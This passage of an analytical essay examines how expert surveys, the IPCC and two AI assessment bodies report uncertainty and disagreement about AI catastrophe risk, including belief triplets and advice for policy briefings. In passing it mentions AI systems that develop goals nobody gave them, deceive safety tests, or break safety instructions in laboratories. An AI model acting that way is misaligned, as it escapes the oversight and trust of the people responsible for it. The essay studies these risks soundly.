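The confidence interval gives a rough estimate of how widely the experts' answers varied. It extends about 4.75 points on either side of the average, which implies a standard error of about 2.4 points. 120 experts listed dangerous capabilities among their subjects. If they all answered, the standard deviation between experts would be about 26.5 points (the standard error times the square root of 120). If only 79% answered, the share who completed all three rounds, it would be about 23.5 points.

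Answers with an average of 21.5% and a standard deviation of 26.5 points must be very lopsided, because none can be below zero. If they followed a beta distribution, the shape that Murphy and colleagues use for percentages, the median answer would be about 9%, the middle half would run from about 1% to 35%, and only about one in eleven would fall inside the bracket. These figures are rough, because real answers probably cluster at round numbers.

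| Statement about the chance of a catastrophe | Figures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the experts' answers | 21.5% | Published |
| Where the average might lie with other experts | 16.9–26.4% | Published |
| Median expert | about 9% | Illustrative |
| Middle half of the experts | about 1–35% | Illustrative |

The law of total variance also gives a rough split between disagreement and the experts' own uncertainty. The variance of the pool is 0.215 × 0.785 = 0.169, and disagreement contributes 0.265² = 0.070, or about 42%. With the smaller standard deviation, the share is about 33%. Both shares are far from those in panel A, where disagreement added nothing, and panel B, where it made up 81% of the variance.

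Saeri and colleagues write that the experts disagreed mainly about the worst outcomes, not the typical level of harm, and more about risks without a historical record, such as dangerous capabilities, than about risks such as cybercrime. They published the data, so an analyst could calculate the median and quartiles, but the project's charts mainly show averages. For example, MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* shows only each risk's average severity and chance of at least "substantial" harm. Dangerous capabilities and competition between developers have the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5, although their average chances of catastrophe are 21.5% and 16.6%.

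One result does show how divided the panel was. Each of the 272 experts could pick the three risks that worried them most, and only 26.8% picked the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks.

Some of the spread probably reflects different ideas of a catastrophe, which could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy. An expert thinking of financial losses and one thinking of mass deaths could agree about AI and still give very different numbers. The estimates also can't be compared directly with those from forecasting tournaments, which gave AI catastrophes a chance of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 but defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths.

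### How the average reached the public

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the main result as a "one-in-five chance", without the bracket or any mention that the experts disagreed. Its opening sentence describes harm that could kill millions, and only further down does it give the full definition, which also counts a loss of more than $100 billion without any deaths. It also presents the five risks as those with the highest chances of catastrophe, but the researchers had ranked them by average severity. The list leaves out governance failure, which experts gave a chance of about 14%, but includes false information, at 12.8%.

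MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses the averages to argue that governments need enforceable rules because voluntary action by developers is not enough. It says that most established frameworks for managing risk would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years intolerable. The page reports that 18 of the 24 risks reach at least 10%, but not how many experts put each risk that high.

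An average can be above a threshold when most of the answers are below it, as in panel B. In the beta illustration, the average is more than twice the threshold, but the median expert's estimate is just under it. A reader who has only the average can't tell that an agency would not intervene if it required a majority of estimates to be above the threshold.

Saeri and colleagues call 10% a reference level and warn that small changes to the definitions of harm could move a risk across it. They also warn against combining the estimates for the 18 risks. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But the risks are probably correlated, and nobody asked the experts for the combined chance.

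### Asking for belief, plausibility and ignorance

Lohn's proposal would collect some of what these surveys leave out. He would keep asking for a probability but add two questions: how certain are you that the catastrophe will happen, and how certain are you that it won't? Whatever remains is ignorance. The answers form a triplet [C, N, I], for certainty in catastrophe, certainty in no catastrophe, and ignorance, which add up to 1. Belief is C, and Plausibility is 1 − N. Lohn calculates the probability from the first two numbers:

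p = C / (C + N)

An estimate of 25%, the concerned group's median before the debate, is consistent with many triplets. An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know everything relevant, as if the catastrophe depended on the roll of a four-sided die. Belief, Plausibility and probability are then all 25%. An expert with the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has almost no evidence either way. The probability is still 0.001/0.004 = 25%, but Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%.

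The triplets show how firmly each expert holds the 25% estimate. Suppose new evidence against a catastrophe moves 0.002 from ignorance to N. The second triplet becomes [0.001, 0.005, 0.994], and its probability falls from 25% to 17%. The first triplet has no ignorance for the evidence to reduce. A regulator deciding whether to pay for research would want to know which triplet is behind an expert's 25%.

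Triplets could also show that a dispute isn't about what it seems to be about. Skeptics with [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] would put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, and concerned experts with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would put it at 25%. Both groups would see equally little evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. Lohn doesn't think this describes the real groups, because their arguments suggest that they also disagree about the evidence for a catastrophe, but nobody asked them the extra questions.

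### Testing the method on conflicting experts

Lohn describes two common rules for combining triplets from experts with independent evidence. Both multiply the experts' certainties together and measure how much they conflict. Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance, while Dempster's rule discards it and scales up what is left. For the earlier pair of experts, who were 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe and 85% and 80% certain there wouldn't be one, the conflict is 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29. Yager's rule produced the Belief of 3% and Plausibility of 32% given for that pair, while Dempster's rule gives 0.03/0.71 = 4.2% for both.

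Panels A and B are a harder test. If all ten experts in each panel claim to have no ignorance and we combine them in one step, the results are:

| Method | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 10% | 10% |
| Yager's rule, Belief to Plausibility | 0–65% | 0–92% |
| Dempster's rule | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Logarithmic pooling | 10% | 2% |

Yager's rule gives panel A a high level of conflict, although its experts all gave the same answer, because it counts each expert's 10% for a catastrophe as conflicting with the 90% that the others give to no catastrophe. Panel A's range is 0 to 65%. Panel B's is wider, but a regulator who saw only panel A's range might conclude that its experts were badly divided. Dempster's rule counts each estimate as new, independent evidence against a catastrophe, so ten estimates of 10% combine to about 3 in 10 billion.

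Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a weighted geometric average, for experts who have judged the same evidence. When the experts express no ignorance, this is the same as the geometric mean of odds. It leaves panel A at 10%, but for panel B it gives a single figure that barely reflects the tenth expert's estimate.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out that Dempster's rule can also produce certainty when experts disagree. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that the next catastrophe will be a cyberattack and another is 99% sure that it will be an engineered disease. Each assigns the remaining 1% to an industrial accident. The accident is the only outcome both consider possible, so the rule assigns it a probability of 100%.

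The rules work better when experts admit a lot of ignorance. If an analyst treats the experts who estimated 15% and 20% as only 30% reliable, their triplets become [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. Both rules then give a Belief of about 8% and a Plausibility of 58% or 59%. But these results depend on the analyst's own judgment that the experts are 30% reliable.

Lohn accepts that experts may be less accurate with these unfamiliar measures than with probabilities, but his main aim is clearer communication. The two extra questions can help with that even without a rule for combining the answers. A briefing could print each expert's triplet, much as Morgan and Keith printed each climate scientist's distribution. Lohn notes that two of the institute's researchers, Rosenberg and Karger (2025), recommend giving more weight to alternative frameworks, including this one, in *Belief updating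 in AI-risk debates*.

A high Plausibility needs careful explanation, because someone who knows nothing about a claim should assign 100% Plausibility to both the claim and its opposite. Lohn suggests that high Plausibility figures may motivate stronger policy, but on their own they show only that evidence against a catastrophe is scarce.

### Why the experts disagree

Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the gap between their two groups to four long-term questions:

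- how long it will take AI to far surpass people in every relevant field;
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction;
- whether killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI;
- how well society will respond to the danger.

The two groups reached these views from different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species drove others extinct, as humans did with many large mammals. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting.

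Koçak and colleagues found a similar divide in podcast debates, where disagreements about existential risk were mainly about causes. One side expects AI to behave largely as its designers intend, and the other expects complex systems to develop behavior that nobody designed. Comments in the Delphi study show the same split. One expert wrote that harm comes from human values that people build into a model, because AI has no goals of its own. Another wrote that dangerous capabilities emerge as systems grow and are therefore hard to predict or control.

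Experts' estimates may also depend on how familiar they are with the arguments. In Severin Field's 2025 survey, 111 AI experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with basic concepts of AI safety. But people who already worry have more reason to study these concepts, so the survey doesn't show that learning them makes people worry. In the follow-up to the tournament, the skeptics understood the concerned group's arguments and still disagreed.

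Research could do more to address some of these reasons for disagreement than others. Tests can show whether current models develop goals that nobody gave them, but they cannot settle how much weight to give a long theoretical argument, so government-funded research is unlikely to bring the two groups to the same probability estimate.

### Should policymakers use these numbers?

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of extinction by AI are too unreliable for policy. They say a probability can be justified by counting similar past events, as insurers do with house fires, by calculating from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroid strikes, or by personal judgment. Extinction by AI has no similar past events and no such theory, which leaves personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor see no good way to check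 that judgment for very rare events, and they think the published estimates may be inflated because people who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to work on it.

The Delphi study gives some support to the concern that survey respondents may not be representative of experts as a whole. It acknowledges that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

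The usual reply is that if nobody can justify an estimate of 20%, nobody can justify 0.12% either, and a government that does nothing is acting as if the risk were small. Moreover, when an estimate could be wrong by a large factor in either direction, the average of the possible values is higher than the middle one. A regulator who thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10% should use 3.7%, not 1%. This argument is weaker if the errors mostly go in one direction, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect.

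Some evidence suggests that the less worried group has erred too. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that the tournament's superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, while the experts gave 24.6%. But these figures cover only advances that did happen, so someone who gave everything a high probability would score well. A fair comparison would also include the advances that didn't happen.

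Estimates of the risk matter most for expensive policies. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, about a year of world output, and a rule would halve the risk. If the rule costs $4 billion, it is worth having whenever the risk is above 0.008%, so both the skeptics, at 0.12%, and the concerned group, at 20%, would support it. If it costs $1 trillion, the threshold is 2%, so only the concerned group would support it. One skeptic similarly wrote that a 1% chance of most people dying should lead to the same response as a 25% chance.

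Narayanan and Kapoor object even to the argument for an inexpensive rule, because if the loss is large enough, the same calculation would justify almost any inexpensive restriction against almost any imagined disaster. Their objection to probabilities without reasons also applies to "the average expert said 21.5%". The written comments from the Delphi study and the cruxes from the follow-up do contain reasons, which people who distrust the percentages can still assess.

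## Official assessments: the climate panel, the AI safety report and the UN panel

Governments get much of their scientific advice from official assessments, in which a committee reviews the published research and agrees on a text. The IPCC has assessed climate change since 1990. The International AI Safety Report has covered AI since 2024, and a United Nations panel on AI published its first report in July 2026. A committee that writes a single text needs some way to tell readers when its members are unsure and when they disagree. The IPCC rates its findings according to written rules, while the two AI assessments rely mostly on ordinary wording.

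### How the IPCC rates a finding

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, ask each team of authors to rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. The team then rates agreement separately, as low, medium or high.

The team uses these two ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. There is no formula for this, so two teams could give the same pair of ratings different levels, as long as confidence tends to rise with both evidence and agreement. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team should print the two ratings without a confidence level.

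Confidence in this sense is about how well founded a finding is. For the probability of an outcome, the IPCC has a separate scale of likelihood:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The terms overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is "likely" as well as "very likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a range of numbers or a full distribution when authors have one. They also warn against using "about as likely as not" when little is known, since readers would take it to mean a roughly even chance.

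The more a team knows, the more precise its finding may be. A team that can't tell whether a quantity will rise or fall should give only its ratings of evidence and agreement. If it knows the direction or rough size of the change, it can add a confidence level. It should give the probability of an event, or a full probability distribution, only when its confidence is high or very high. The chapter must always include what the note calls a "traceable account" of how the team reached its ratings.

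### Will the Atlantic currents collapse?

In 2013, the IPCC judged with high confidence that the Atlantic overturning circulation was "very unlikely" to collapse abruptly this century under the emissions scenarios it considered. "Very unlikely" means a probability of 10% or less. Under the IPCC's guidance note, authors first judge the strength of evidence such as climate models and ocean measurements, and how well the results agree. If this gives them high confidence, they can then estimate a probability.

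By 2021, the IPCC had only medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse before 2100, and it gave no likelihood. The note requires this omission, but the omission left planners with less information just when scientists had become less sure. Medium confidence that the circulation will not collapse is compatible with either a 5% or a 30% chance of collapse.

Neither version shows whether the scientists disagreed. In Zickfeld and colleagues' 2007 interviews, three of the 12 scientists put the chance above 40%, assuming 4°C of warming. The IPCC may have had good reasons for a much lower figure, such as newer models or scenarios with less warming. But a reader of "very unlikely (high confidence)" can't tell whether a quarter of the specialists still disagreed.

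### Agreement among papers and agreement among experts

In IPCC usage, agreement is mainly a property of the research. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, the 2005 guidance defined it as "the level of concurrence in the literature on a particular finding". The 2010 note does not define agreement this way, but it still applies the term to findings and does not call for counting experts.

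Published results can agree even when experts disagree. For example, ten papers might all report that a certain test catches deceptive AI systems, but if they all used the same three systems, half the experts may doubt that the test would work on newer ones. Experts can also agree when published results conflict, if most specialists know that one group used faulty data.

Published papers on AI may well show more agreement than exists among experts. Researchers who worry that people will lose control of AI write papers about it, while those who find the idea far-fetched have less reason to publish on it. A team that rated expert agreement by reading the papers would miss many of the skeptics.

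The ratings for evidence and agreement also overlap, because the note counts consistency as part of the evidence. If evidence is robust only when several independent lines of research point the same way, it is hard to see how robust evidence could occur with low agreement, although the note includes that combination.

The 2010 note also gave the IPCC's three working groups the same procedure, starting with evidence and agreement. In the 2007 assessment, one group had rated evidence and agreement, another had combined confidence with likelihood, and the third had mostly used likelihood. The new note removed the numbers from the confidence scale as well. Under the 2005 guidance, "high confidence" had meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, which was easy to confuse with a likelihood. An outside review of the IPCC in August 2010 had recommended that authors stop using confidence to attach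 probabilities to vaguely defined outcomes. The IPCC kept the 2010 note for its sixth assessment, published between 2021 and 2023.

### How IPCC authors read their own scale

In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (2022), Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues surveyed authors working on the sixth assessment in 2018. Respondents saw seven of the nine combinations of evidence and agreement and chose a confidence level for each. Between 210 and 247 answered each of these questions.

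Their confidence rose with both ratings, but slightly more with evidence than with agreement, so a low confidence level is a better sign of thin evidence than of conflict. Kause and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because the note explains how to judge evidence in more detail than how to judge agreement. Conflict also made more authors refuse to choose a level. When the evidence was robust, 3% refused if agreement was high and 14% if it was low.

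The authors also gave probability ranges for "likely" and "very unlikely", each with high and with medium confidence. The ranges were about 3.4 percentage points wider beside "medium confidence", and their ends moved towards 50%. Many did not fit the IPCC's own definitions:

| Wording | Share of ranges that fit the official definition |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
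| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

Many authors therefore seem to treat medium confidence as a reason to make a probability less extreme, although the note tells them not to read confidence as a probability. This makes sense, because someone who doubts the research behind a claim that a disaster is very unlikely should think the disaster somewhat more likely than the claim suggests. But if the writer follows the note and the reader makes this adjustment, the reader will infer a different probability from the one the writer meant.

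The note is unclear about when the two scales may appear together. Under one paragraph, authors with high or very high confidence need not state it beside a probability, which implies that authors with lower confidence may give a probability if they state that confidence. Under another, authors should have high or very high confidence before giving a likelihood for an event. IPCC authors have given likelihoods with lower confidence, as in one sentence in the survey, where they judge it very unlikely, with medium confidence, that the average temperature for 2016 to 2035 will be more than 1.5°C above that of the late 19th century.

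Kause and colleagues surveyed authors who volunteered, many of whom may have been new to the IPCC, so officials might read the terms differently. The terms are easy to mix up even for people who study them. The paper gives the range for "exceptionally unlikely" as 0–10% in one place and the range for "very likely" as 66–100% in another, and neither matches the IPCC's table.

### What a confidence level hides

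Two findings can both be rated "medium confidence" for opposite reasons. One may depend on a few studies that agree, and the other on many good studies that conflict. A government that wanted to learn more should pay for new studies in the first case and find out why the existing ones conflict in the second, but it can't tell from the rating alone which case applies.

One IPCC author told Kause and colleagues that evidence and agreement can't be "squashed into a single confidence statement" and that they use only the separate ratings. The IPCC's defense is that the chapter must explain both ratings, so anyone can look them up. That works for a specialist with time to read the chapter, but a minister usually sees only the summary, where the confidence level often appears without the two ratings.

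Another author raised an objection from social science, asking, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" When experts belong to rival schools of thought, readers learn little about what each school predicts from a rating of the whole literature. This is likely to be a problem for AI assessments too, since much of the argument is about which theory of the technology to trust.

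Critics have also argued that seeking consensus hides extreme possibilities. In *The Limits of Consensus* (*Science*, 2007), Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued that governments now needed a full account of the uncertainty more than another consensus. Their main example was the IPCC's projection that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm by the end of the century. The projection left out the possibility that ice would flow into the sea ever faster, because the models couldn't yet represent this well.

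Some of the scientists who wrote the IPCC report replied that it openly stated this omission and warned that larger rises were possible. This is true, but people can drop the caveat much more easily than the number when they reuse the projection. An engineer who copied "59 cm" into a design as the worst case would have made a mistake that the scientists had tried to prevent.

The 2010 note partly addressed the criticism. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to describe the tails of a distribution, with numbers if possible, because an unlikely outcome can still do great damage. In 2021, the IPCC accordingly showed a sea-level rise approaching 2 meters outside its main range. But Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell authors to present low-confidence findings only in areas of major concern, so an extreme possibility with little evidence appears only if the team considers it important enough.

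This may help explain why IPCC authors have used high confidence levels more often since the first assessment in 1990, a trend that Kause and colleagues mention. Climate science has improved, but authors may also have learned to choose findings that will earn a high rating.

### The International AI Safety Report

At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 30 countries agreed to support a shared scientific report on advanced AI. Bengio, a computer scientist, chairs the project. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Two shorter "key updates" in late 2025 covered developments that could not wait for the next edition. Independent academics write the text, and the governments nominate experts to comment on it.

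The AI safety report has no scale like the IPCC's and describes uncertainty and disagreement in sentences, which works better than a rating would on some subjects. The 2025 edition describes three views among experts on whether people will lose control of AI systems. Some find it implausible, others think it likely, and a third group considers it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. An IPCC-style rating of "limited evidence, low agreement" would have been shorter but left out what the experts believe.

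The passage still does not indicate how many experts hold each view, so the group that expects a loss of control could be 5% of them or 50%. It also gives no numbers for "likely" or "implausible", so the three groups could be as far apart as the skeptics and the concerned forecasters in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, or much closer.

The AI safety report uses different wording when evidence is thin. Its 2026 edition explains that several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The developers share this uncertainty because nobody has run the experiment that would settle the question. The passage doesn't suggest that they disagree about whether the models are dangerous.

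The AI safety report is less clear about the pace of progress. The 2025 edition says AI's abilities might improve slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly over the coming months and years. The 2026 edition gives a similar range for the years to 2030, in which progress slows, continues at its current rate or speeds up sharply. These ranges could mean that each expert thinks all the outcomes are possible, or that some experts are confident of a slowdown and others of an acceleration. A regulator would want to know which, because if experts confidently disagree, events will soon show that some of them are wrong, and the regulator can then learn whom to trust.

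The chair and writers decide how to use the comments they receive, and mostly attribute differing views to unnamed "experts". Bengio has acknowledged that contributors disagree on both small and large questions. Readers depend on the writers to choose which of those disagreements to include and to describe them fairly.

### The UN panel's report

The UN General Assembly set up its own panel in 2025, with 40 members from around the world who serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, co-chair the panel. Its task includes documenting disagreement as well as consensus.

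The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) opens with a disclaimer that the text represents "a broad consensus among its members" and that members need not endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning that it is not unanimous. Readers cannot tell from the text which points some members rejected, or how many members did, so a doubtful reader could apply the disclaimer to any sentence.

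The panel reports uncertainty most clearly where evidence is thin. It lists subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on jobs, the environment and the economy as a whole. On biological weapons, it writes that studies show AI lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but that the extent of the danger is "poorly understood". This is useful because readers learn both what the studies have found and what they have left open.

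The panel marks disagreement less often. In a passage on elections, it writes that some experts link recent cases to interference using AI, while others dispute this. Elsewhere it says that "some forecasters" expect AI to speed up its own development. The panel uses words such as "may" and "likely" throughout, but doesn't define them as the IPCC does.

#### Where the panel mixes the two

The panel writes that forecasts of AI's economic effects "span an order of magnitude". Its examples are a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years, a 5% to 7% increase in economic output over the same period, and a roughly tenfold rise in output under full automation. These are answers to different questions, since the tenfold rise comes from a scenario that assumes machines take over nearly all work. The economists who calculated it need not think that scenario likely.

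Economists do disagree when they estimate the same thing. Karger and colleagues review several estimates of how much AI will add each year to total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labor and capital don't explain. One economist expects about 0.07 percentage points, while two other groups give 0.25 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1.3 points. The UN panel attributes such differences to assumptions about how quickly firms will adopt AI and how many new tasks it will create.

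The panel then offers a survey result as a reference point for the range, describing it as "an AI contribution" to productivity of about 1.2% a year by 2030. The figure comes from the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, but they were forecasting productivity growth from all causes, as the panel's footnote indicates. Over ten years, 1.2% a year adds up to nearly 13%, while the lowest forecast of AI's contribution is 0.71%. A reader who compared the two would see an 18-fold disagreement, but much of the gap comes from comparing different quantities.

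The same footnote adds that "the vast majority of expert disagreement is within scenarios" and that the debate is about how labor markets absorb AI, not whether AI advances. This is roughly right about the disagreement, since economists' growth forecasts for 2030 differed far more within scenarios than over which scenario will happen. But the footnote omits the economists' own uncertainty, which made up more than 80% of the variance. Readers would picture two camps of economists, when most were unsure and gave fairly similar forecasts. The word "debate" fits better for labor force participation in 2050, where disagreement made up about 40% of the variance.

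Part of the confusion may come from the original paper. Karger and colleagues write in their summary that "most disagreement reflects uncertainty about economic effects", by which they mean that economists disagree mainly about what AI will do to the economy. A hurried assessor could easily read this as a statement about how unsure the economists are.

In another passage, the panel treats conflicting studies as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. It reports that young workers in the US occupations most exposed to AI have lost jobs relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. The panel's interpretation may be right, but the Danish researchers found a similar decline among young workers, without a strong link to firms' use of AI. The conflict between the studies may therefore be about whether AI caused the decline, not whether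 it happened in Denmark. The panel is more careful in its list of gaps, where it writes that research doesn't yet allow a clear conclusion about jobs.

### What panel members said in public

Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause "catastrophic harm", whether on its own or because of malicious users.

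Other members sounded different at a UN event on September 21, 2026. Joëlle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive on the panel, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. She was responding to people from the industry, including a former Anthropic employee who had said that AI developers believe the technology will wipe out humanity before 2030. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, citing the news agency AFP, reported that Ressa also wanted people to talk about the risks differently. She said some had long treated AI as the end of everything and others as nothing to worry about, while the truth was more complicated.

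At the same event, Bengio asked people to separate what scientists know about AI's risks from what they can only reasonably infer, and said that experts still disagree about the inferences. He did not defend the prediction about 2030.

These remarks are compatible, because a scientist can dislike frightening predictions and also accept that nobody can guarantee safety. "Cannot guarantee" fits a 0.1% chance of catastrophe as well as a 50% chance. In Lohn's terms, the statement gives catastrophe some Plausibility but leaves its Belief largely unspecified. Barral's remark gives no probability either. The two may disagree strongly about the risk, or only about how to talk about it.

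The summary of the panel's report warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems don't exist yet. It doesn't state how likely members think a catastrophe is or whether they disagree about it. The panel's list of subjects on which it can't draw confident conclusions also omits loss of control, although the panel presents the list only as examples. It would have been useful for governments to know in July about the disagreement over inferences that Bengio described in September.

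The three bodies compare as follows:

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it rates | Evidence, agreement, confidence and, for some findings, likelihood | No formal scale; describes evidence and expert views in words | No formal scale; lists gaps in the evidence |
| Who judges | The team that writes each chapter | The chair and the writers, after comments from other experts | The 40 members together |
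| How it records dissent | Chapters describe differing views that have scientific support; governments can ask the IPCC to record objections | Mostly as the views of unnamed groups of experts | A general disclaimer and a few mentions of differing views |

### Should scientific bodies seek consensus on AI?

A common text lets governments with different interests start negotiations from the same facts, as the UN panel intended when it published its report a few days before a meeting of governments in Geneva. It also helps a ministry with no AI specialists, which can't weigh 40 separate opinions and would be tempted to pick the expert it already agreed with. A joint finding is also harder for a company to dismiss as one scientist's opinion.

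Open disagreement can also help people who want to discredit the science. One IPCC author complained to Kause and colleagues that opponents often use statements of uncertainty to dismiss the whole assessment. Dieckmann and colleagues found that some readers take disagreement among experts as a sign of incompetence or bias. Unlike averaging separate forecasts, working toward agreement can also improve what the experts know, because they have to explain their evidence to one another.

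But Mastrandrea and colleagues warn in the note that people who discuss a question as a group tend to converge on one view and become too sure of it. They suggest that authors write down their own assessments before the discussion starts. Otherwise some views may never be properly considered, and the final range may be too narrow.

Consensus can also make disagreement look like shared ignorance. Suppose 20 members of a panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1%, and the other 20 put it at 30%. The first group won't sign a sentence that calls the risk substantial, and the second won't sign one that calls it negligible. They can all sign "a catastrophe is possible, but its probability is highly uncertain". A panel of 40 people who all had no idea how likely a catastrophe was would sign the same sentence. A government reading it would probably fund more research on AI in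 general, when it could first have asked the two groups what knowledge or assumptions led them to such different answers.

Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy. In Cooke's data, panels whose members agreed more were not reliably better, and in the study of radiologists a large majority was sometimes confidently wrong. An AI panel can test its consensus on some questions, such as whether current systems sometimes break their safety instructions in a laboratory, but not on the chance of a catastrophe decades from now.

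Bengio's distinction suggests that a panel should try to agree on what tests and measurements have shown. If it can't, the reasons for the disagreement will usually point to a test that could help resolve it. The panel has less to gain from agreeing on a single statement about what may follow from those results, and could instead report its members' own estimates and their reasons.

One objection to publishing the estimates of the UN panel's members is that they are not a random sample of AI experts. The UN chose them partly to represent every region. The share of members who hold a view is therefore no guide to the probability that it is correct, as Keith argued about climate scientists. Some members might also come under pressure from an employer or a government if their estimates became public. Anonymous answers would reduce that pressure, and printing every answer without an average would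 make it harder to mistake the shares for probabilities.

Such a poll would take little of the members' time. According to the page for the United Nations' *Preliminary Report*, the panel's next annual report will inform a second meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. If the 40 members wrote down their estimates before drafting that report, governments could see whether the September remarks reflected different views of the danger or only different ways of talking about it.

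## How to write a briefing that reports the two separately

If the UN panel polls its members, an adviser will have to condense 40 sets of answers into a page a minister can read in a few minutes. Reporting disagreement and uncertainty separately adds only a few sentences to that page. But the adviser has to plan for it before contacting the experts, because nobody can work out an expert's range from a best guess.

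### Choosing the panel

How much disagreement a briefing shows depends largely on which experts are chosen. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, tells its analysts to assemble a panel that represents all points of view. Morgan gives the same advice in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* (2014), because an elicitation, unlike an opinion poll, is meant to show the range of responsible judgment in a field. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, acknowledges that the mix of experts almost certainly affected its results.

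A panel with someone from every school of thought can't show how many experts in the field belong to each school. The briefing should therefore explain how the adviser chose the panel, and avoid phrases such as "most experts think". The adviser can also recalculate the average without each school in turn. Without its tenth expert, panel B's average falls from 10% to 1%, and a minister should know that the figure depends on including that one person. *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the UK government's manual on sound analysis, advises analysts to keep a log of who made each assumption and who approved it. The log should also include the choice of experts.

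### Seven steps

1. Ask every expert for a range. Dstl's *The Probabilistic Elicitation of Subjective Data*, from the UK's defense laboratory, warns that experts' figures often reach decision-makers as single numbers, so important decisions may rest on estimates the experts were unsure of. The question needs careful wording. According to *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, experts sometimes report how much patients differ from one another when the question was about their own uncertainty. An AI expert could make the same mistake by giving the spread between industries. For a yes/no event, ask what finding would change the expert's probability, and by how much. Let experts answer "outside my expertise", an option that the flame retardant panel missed.

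2. Print the individual ranges before any average. People who start from one number tend not to move far enough away from it, so a minister who reads the average first may see every other answer as a deviation from it. Leave out the names. Tetlock told the conference that Harvard Kennedy School covered that prominent forecasters have little incentive to give explicit numbers, because they risk losing status if they are wrong. EFSA's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014), from the European Food Safety Authority, adds that experts who face no consequences may take too little care. An adviser can keep the names on file and ask the experts to defend their answers in private.

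3. Report the spread of central answers and the typical width of a range in two sentences. Adamczewski suggests wording of this kind for the 2023 survey of AI researchers. It first gives the dates by which the median expert thinks full automation is 20% and 80% likely, then states that the experts disagreed substantially and gives the middle half of their answers. His shorter versions, for readers with less time, drop the disagreement. An adviser who is short of space should cut something else.

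4. Say which experts share evidence, since two experts who rely on the same test report are little better than one. Morgan usually takes a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature to interviews. When an answer conflicts with published work, the colleague points this out. Some experts have forgotten the work, but more often they know it and distrust its measurements. Either reply shows the adviser what the estimate is based on.

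5. Name the question that divides the camps, so that the minister can pay for research on it. In many of Morgan's interviews, experts sort a set of cards, each naming a factor that might affect the answer. They sort the cards first by how strongly each factor affects the answer, then by how much it adds to their uncertainty. A card that one camp puts near the top and the other near the bottom is a good place to start looking.

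6. State what each camp's view implies for the rule under discussion. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, suggests that it may be best to leave conflicting judgments uncombined and see how each affects the assessment. Combining them too early can also make a rule look worthwhile when every expert would reject it, as in the earlier example of two experts who disagreed about both the risk and the rule's effect.

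7. Give the average last, and say how you calculated it. Answers of 0.1% and 10% can combine to 5% under one rule and 0.2% under another, so an average without its method is hard to interpret.

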